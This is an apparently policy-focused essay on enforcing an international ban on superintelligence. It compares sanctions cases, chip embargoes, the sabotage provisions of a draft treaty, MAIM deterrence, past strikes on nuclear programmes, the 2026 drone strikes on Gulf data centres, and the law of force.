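Two nuclear programmes and a treaty on industrial chemicals show how much the results can differ.

| | North Korea | Libya | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and pressure | Energy deal from 1994; UN sanctions from 2006 | UN sanctions from 1992; secret talks in 2003 | Trade limits on non-members from 1990; funding from 1991 |
| Outcome | First nuclear test in 2006; about 50 warheads by 2025 | Gave up its programme in December 2003 | Every UN member had joined by 2009 |
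| Cost | About $1.5 billion spent on unfinished reactors; exports down 86 percent in 2018 | $33 billion in losses, by Libya's own estimate | More than $4 billion in aid to poorer countries |

Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for a promise of two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil from the United States, South Korea and Japan. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil deliveries stopped, and within months North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

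UN sanctions on North Korea began only after its first nuclear test. They remained fairly narrow until 2016 and 2017, when the Security Council banned most of its main exports. The economy shrank by about 4 percent in 2018, according to South Korea's central bank. The next year Kim Jong Un offered to close the country's main nuclear complex in return for relief from most of those sanctions. President Trump wanted more, and the talks collapsed. The strongest sanctions brought an offer only after North Korea had tested six bombs and come to regard nuclear weapons as its best protection.

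Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had less to give up and more to gain from a deal. He had bought equipment from Khan's network but had never enriched a significant amount of uranium. UN sanctions had limited flights, arms sales and oil equipment since 1992, and Libya needed foreign companies to repair its oil industry. In 1999 it handed over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner, and it later agreed to pay the victims' families up to $2.7 billion. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port, which showed Libya how much they knew. Gaddafi renounced his nuclear weapons programme that December, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions within a year.

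Sanctions, the discovery of the shipment and the recent invasion of Iraq all pressed Gaddafi to disarm, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Such bargains have been harder to make since 2011, when NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was then killed. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry called the disarmament deal a trick to leave Libya defenceless. A coalition that asked a government to surrender its chips would have to explain why the same could not happen again.

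The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. They could exempt a non-member that showed it was keeping to the limits. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid their extra costs. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, whose exporters feared losing their markets, joined in 1992.

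Advocates of an AI treaty could copy most of the Montreal Protocol's approach. A government that kept to the limits could continue to buy permitted chips even if it did not want to sign, which might suit Taiwan or France. But chemical companies already had substitutes for the banned substances or could soon develop them, so the Protocol's fund only had to pay for the switch. Existing AI models can replace some of what a country would lose under a ban, but nothing can replace the military advantage that some leaders expect from superintelligence. The Protocol also took 22 years to reach universal membership.

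The Protocol's most serious known violation happened in a member state. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The team traced the rise to eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews in which staff at 18 Chinese companies admitted using the gas. Measurements in South Korea and Japan then showed that eastern China accounted for about half or more of the increase. The Chinese government inspected thousands of businesses and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

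The violation lasted about six years but ended soon after it was discovered, because the Chinese government had little reason to protect small foam makers. It delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. Scientists detected it because the gas spreads through the atmosphere to measuring stations that no government can close. Secret AI training leaves no such trace, and a coalition might not survive six years of it.

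### An embargo that Washington and Beijing both enforce

Sanctions often fail because another country trades with the target. China has done this for North Korea and Iran, and it is the main destination for smuggled AI chips. If it joined an embargo, its police could shut down the dealers who now sell those chips openly, and Huawei would not supply countries that Nvidia had cut off. The United States, China and the American allies that make chips, memory and lithography machines would then control nearly everything a holdout needed. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found in 2009 that sanctions by several countries succeed more often than sanctions by one, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. Barnett thinks a few holdouts might be manageable under such pressure, but that enough untracked hardware in their hands could make the whole ban unworkable.

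North Korea is a partial test, because China voted for the sanctions of 2016 and 2017 and at first enforced them strictly enough to ruin North Korea's exports. But China kept supplying some oil because it feared that the North Korean government might collapse, and it later relaxed enforcement. An AI embargo could weaken in the same way if China wanted to spare Pakistan, or the United States wanted to spare Israel. However, an AI embargo could be much better timed, because North Korea already had nuclear weapons when the strictest sanctions took effect, while most possible AI holdouts still depend on the coalition for every new chip.

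A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will endure great hardship to get it. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said in 1965 that if India built the bomb, his people would "eat grass or leaves, even go hungry" to get one too. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite years of American sanctions.

A simple calculation shows how denying chips and imposing sanctions reinforce each other. Suppose sanctions cost the target a share s of its national income each year, and the project takes T years with a chance p of success. The government will carry on if

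p × V > s × T,

where V is what it expects to gain, measured in years of national income. Take sanctions that cost 5 percent of income a year, somewhat more than North Korea's economy shrank in 2018. If the target already has enough chips to finish in two years with a 30 percent chance of success, it will carry on for a gain worth just four months' income. If a shortage of chips stretches the project to ten years and reduces the chance to 5 percent, the gain has to exceed ten years' income.

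The numbers are illustrative. A leader who expected lasting supremacy might still accept the second bargain, but one who also believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would refuse both. The hardest governments to influence are those that are certain AI will be decisive and equally certain that they can control it.

Sanctions on such a government might not work in time. Libya gave in eleven years after the first UN measures against it, and Iran accepted its interim deal almost seven years after the first UN sanctions on its nuclear programme. A country that already had 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks. The coalition would have to make its threats credible before the run began, because sanctions imposed afterwards would probably not stop the government from finishing it.

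## Sabotage and military strikes

A coalition that could not wait for sanctions to work would have to damage the project. Article XII of the draft agreement allows this. A rival proposal from 2025 would have governments deter one another by threatening such damage, without a treaty.

### What Article XII permits

Under the draft agreement, any member may take "Protective Actions" against a state or private group, inside or outside the agreement, if it has credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. Scher and colleagues mention cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member should first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

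The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical" and may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The attacker must stop when the coalition certifies that the banned work has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

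The other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. This is a lot to ask of a government whose data centre a rival has just bombed. Its remedy would be a review by the Executive Council, which could call for sanctions on the attacker if it found the action unnecessary or badly targeted. But the review would come after the attack, and the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

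Members can act without permission, but the agreement offers a quicker alternative when one member suspects another. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must open a site within 24 hours if the Council orders an inspection. Those steps would take about a quarter of the three weeks in which 500,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues hope members would wait for the result, but concede that no agreement can restrain a state that thinks its security is at stake.

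Most arms control treaties do not mention the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues want the proposed agreement to state it openly because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written rule can also limit abuse. MIRI adds that governments that understand the danger might attack AI projects anyway, so the agreement tries to give them alternatives. Its weakness is that each member judges the evidence for itself. Operation Desert Fox, one of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, illustrates the risk. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 because it had obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the same two governments invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that American investigators later concluded it had abandoned in the 1990s.

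### Deterrence without a treaty

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state and might be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals. Because those rivals could not rely on a promise not to do so, they would sabotage the project before it was finished, first covertly and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter governments from seeking sole control.

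The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM a government threatens to make an AI project fail, so it does not need weapons that survive a first strike. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

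| | Article XII | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A treaty | Each state's interest in its own survival |
| Trigger | Credible evidence of banned work aimed at superintelligence | A rival's bid for dominance, especially through fully automated AI research |
| Source of information | Declarations, inspections and spies | Mainly spies at first, with inspections later |
| Limits on force | Last resort, public statement, later review | Gradual escalation, which governments explain to each other |
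| AI development that may continue | Training below 10^24 FLOP | Anything that rivals will tolerate |

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney estimates how likely deterrence is to work if the United States leads in AI and China makes the threats. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of success. The figures are personal judgements, and the steps are less independent than the multiplication assumes. For example, Delaney notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to hit back.

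### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest example of a red line is a huge number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is the last possible moment to react. Researchers hand over their work to AI gradually, so a government could keep moving towards full automation without taking any single step that seemed worth a war. Foreign spies would also struggle to judge how close it was, since even the developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Inspections would help, and the threat of attack is supposed to persuade rivals to accept them, but a government without inspectors would not know when to make the threat.

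Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which is enough time to intervene. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. That example is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a grid failure, but a laboratory can automate its research a little further every month without outsiders noticing.

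MIRI's alternative, which the draft agreement adopts, is to set limits much earlier, on things that outsiders can count, such as chip factories and large concentrations of chips. These limits are much clearer, but they are far below the point of danger. A holdout that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the limit and still have a weaker model than those anyone can download. Few governments would go to war over that, and the holdout would know it. It could then train a slightly larger model, and another after that. The coalition would have to decide in advance which violations to answer with sanctions and which with force, but Article XII leaves that decision to each member.

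### Whether sabotage would stop a project

According to MIRI, interference with a training run would set the developer back only as far as the last good copy it had saved. Malicious software that destroyed chips would probably not reach all of them before the owner switched the rest off. The MIRI essay describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides' projects but did not stop them.

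The target could also adapt. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect a determined government to rebuild, move its training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily. They add that protection would take money and time away from research, so the threat would slow a rival even if nobody carried it out. That argument holds for a race between two frontier laboratories, but less so for a secret project that a government designed from the start to be hidden, which even a capable attacker would have to find before striking.

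How much an attack delays training depends heavily on the share of chips it destroys. A holdout with 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days. The run would take about 26 days if an attack disabled 11 percent of the chips, and nearly eight months if it destroyed 90 percent. The 11 percent figure is MIRI's estimate of the share of centrifuges within reach that were affected by Stuxnet, the best-known act of sabotage against a nuclear programme.

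### Five attacks on nuclear programmes

| Attack | Delay | What the target rebuilt or hid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Ended one reactor project; may have hastened work on a bomb | A secret uranium enrichment programme | Good on what Iraq did next, disputed on what it would have done otherwise |
| Syria, 2007 | 19 years so far | No known second reactor | Good on the destruction, although Syria denied that it was a reactor |
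| Iran, Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Estimates from almost nothing to two years | Replacement centrifuges within months | Moderate; no government has officially admitted the attack |
| Iran, June 2025 | Early estimates from a few months to two years | A stock of enriched uranium that inspectors could not check | Weak, because inspectors lost access |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Weak, for the same reason |

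On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, though French technicians and international inspectors would have made that hard to hide. After the raid Saddam Hussein turned to uranium enrichment, hid the work from inspectors and gave it far more money and staff. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack had turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Iraq was perhaps one to three years from a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and later inspections ended the programme.

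The attack on Syria was far more successful. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged "very likely" to have been a nuclear reactor. American officials said that North Korea had helped to build it. Syria cleared away the ruins and did not retaliate. Israel made restraint easier for President Bashar al-Assad by not officially admitting the attack until 2018, which spared him a public humiliation. Article XII would make such silence difficult because it requires a public statement. Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, also contributed to the long delay in its nuclear program. But most possible AI holdouts resemble Syria in needing foreign help to build one large facility.

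Stuxnet was a computer worm, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, that wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. American officials later told *The New York Times* that their sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts think the effect was tiny, because Iran replaced the machines quickly and its output of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010. The worm killed nobody, and Iran did not start a war over it.

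In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the underground plant at Fordow. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon soon spoke of one to two years. The attack destroyed machines and buildings, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the international inspectors, which left outsiders knowing less about the programme than before. At the end of 2025 the inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

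The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, which suggests that neither thought the first campaign had delayed the nuclear programme enough. This time they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Estimates of how much this war delayed the programme are unreliable because nobody outside Iran knew what state the programme was in when the war began. The war also went far beyond the narrow action against specific facilities that Article XII describes.

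Force can evidently delay a programme, but the attacker may have to attack again, and the target learns to hide. A coalition enforcing an AI ban would have one advantage that Israel lacked when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. Iraq could buy equipment abroad, often openly, to seek another route to the bomb. If the coalition controlled the supply of chips, a holdout could not easily replace the ones it had lost.

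### The data centres hit in the Gulf

Iran's retaliation in March 2026 gave the first direct evidence of what happens when somebody bombs a large commercial data centre. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). Some early accounts, including Kahn (2026), went slightly further than Amazon and described all three as struck. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted the company's facilities. It also cites the Uptime Institute, a data centre research firm, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

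AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and disrupted banking and payments. Later in March, drone activity interrupted the Bahrain region again. *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (Capacity, 2026) reported that AWS did not say whether its buildings were directly damaged. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the whole Bahrain region was still effectively offline.

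A few drones can put an ordinary data centre out of action for at least six months, even when one of the world's richest companies owns it. Data centres are much easier targets than a centrifuge plant inside a mountain, because they stand above ground and depend on power and cooling equipment that is hard to protect.

The strikes are weaker evidence that bombing would end an AI project. They hit general cloud facilities, and nobody has reported that these were being used to train a frontier model. AWS told its customers to move their work to other regions, and a government with several data centres could also move its work. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it only in the damaged facilities, whereas a developer would probably keep copies of a model elsewhere, since it fits on a portable drive. The model and the knowledge of how to train it would probably survive an attack that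 destroyed the chips.

ALpha state whose data centres are attacked may also build the next ones underground. The Emirates was considering this by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Cooling would make underground data centres expensive, but a government that feared an attack might pay for it. Attackers also risk retaliation. Iran could do little to stop the American and Israeli strikes, so it hit commercial targets in neighbouring countries that host American forces. A coalition that owned most of the world's data centres would have far more of them to lose than the holdout it attacked.

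### What international law allows

The UN Charter bans threatening force against another state as well as using it, so both Article XII and MAIM need a legal justification even if nobody carries out an attack. Cyber sabotage can also count as force. In 2013, a group of legal experts convened by a NATO-backed centre agreed that Stuxnet had been a use of force because it physically destroyed equipment.

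The UN Charter allows force in two situations. The Security Council may authorise it to protect international peace, and Article 51 recognises a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting first. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Their traditional test, which comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over a ship destroyed in 1837, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A coalition that bombed a data centre months before anyone had finished building a superintelligence would have trouble meeting that test.

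The law of self-defence concerns attacks, but the disaster that MIRI fears most is an accident. A government that lost control of its own superintelligence would not have attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a government expects to stay in control, its pursuit of total dominance is itself the aggression, and that norms will change as national security officials come to understand this. The norms would have to change a great deal. In 1981 Israel said it had destroyed the Iraqi reactor in self-defence, and the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. States that break this rule often escape punishment, though. The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, and it never condemned the attack on Syria.

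The Security Council could solve the legal problem if its five permanent members agreed. Its decisions bind every member of the UN, including states that have refused a treaty. In 2004 it used this power to require all governments to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups. But any permanent member can veto a resolution, so the Council could never authorise force against Russia or France without that country's consent, and Russia or China could block force against a friendly state. Washington and Beijing would therefore need Russia, France and Britain to agree, the three permanent members without a guaranteed seat on the agreement's own council.

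Without such a resolution, a holdout would be in a strong legal position. Because it never agreed to the treaty, it would not be bound by any promise the members make to one another not to retaliate, and it could defend itself and ask other non-members to help. The members' obligations under the Charter also take priority over any other treaty they sign.

Consent gives the coalition a better argument against a member that cheats, although lawyers disagree about whether a government can consent in advance to an attack it later opposes. In an awkward precedent, a 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to protect the constitution of Cyprus, with the sole aim of restoring it. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek government, and Turkish troops have stayed in the north of the island since. Article XII of the coalition's treaty forbids permanent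 occupation, but a member determined to stay could ignore that rule too.

### Weak holdouts and nuclear-armed ones

All the attacks above were on countries without nuclear weapons. Of the possible holdouts whose hardware is best known, only the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also lack them. India, France, Israel, Russia and North Korea all have nuclear weapons.

The coalition could credibly threaten a Gulf state with force, but it would hardly need to, because a country like the Emirates already depends on the United States for protection and chips. In general, threats of force are most credible against the countries that are easiest to influence by other means. Force might still matter if such a government suddenly seized a foreign-owned data centre on its territory and began a banned run. The coalition would know where the chips were and could disable the site quickly, with little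 fear of a devastating response.

Great powers have usually backed away from attacking a state that could do them or their allies terrible harm. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main reactor but negotiated instead, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in and around Seoul. North Korea had at most one or two nuclear weapons at the time and has about 50 now.

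Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A month earlier, India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. In both cases the fighting stayed limited because neither side was trying to take away something the other considered essential to its survival. A government that had defied the rest of the world to build a superintelligence might consider its data centres essential to its survival.

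Wildeford and Delaney expect that nuclear-armed states could deter attacks on their AI projects. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would produce this danger with or without their proposal, and that gradual escalation gives both sides chances to stop. The second point depends on each government reading the other's signals correctly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda, rates the risk of war as high in a world where governments hold AI back by threatening sabotage, and says such a world stays stable only while rivals can see each other's projects clearly.

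A formal model of the AI race, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), helps to explain when fear of nuclear war would hold a government back. In an ordinary nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives. It will strike first only if the gain from success exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the destruction if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. If π is one half, the gain has to exceed D plus twice I, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The paper argues that this restraint disappears in a race to build AI that outmatches everyone, because a country that waits is no safer if its rival carries on.

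The same reasoning applies to a coalition deciding whether to attack a nuclear-armed holdout, since doing nothing may not keep it safe either. If a superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as bad as a nuclear war, as Scher and colleagues roughly assume, and the direct costs of the attack are small by comparison, attacking makes sense when

s × p > e,

where p is the chance that the project would end in catastrophe if left alone, s is the chance that the attack prevents this, and e is the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war.

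| Chance of catastrophe if nobody attacks (p) | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war if the attack is 50 percent likely to work | The same if it is 10 percent likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 47.5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent |

A leader who shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster might therefore accept a very large risk, which would make the threat credible. One who put the danger at 10 percent, as many experts do, would accept very little risk, especially if the attack would probably only cause a delay. The holdout also has to know which kind of leader it faces. A government willing to build superintelligence probably thinks the danger is small, and may assume that the coalition's leaders privately agree. Strict limits on the coalition's own companies would be the best evidence that they don't.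 Barnett still worries that leaders might not commit to using force.

Some researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, would rather make attacks on AI projects pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, much as protected nuclear forces reduced the temptation to strike first in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. These measures might well make a war between the United States and China less likely, but they would also weaken enforcement, because a data centre built to survive a rival's attack could also withstand one by a coalition. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could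 see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

Covert sabotage is the most credible form of force against a nuclear-armed holdout, because the target can choose not to respond to an attack that nobody has admitted. Iran's reaction to Stuxnet supports this, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The highest estimate is that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by two years. A coalition that wanted to hold back Russia or India for decades would have to repeat such an operation many times, against a government that knew what to look for.
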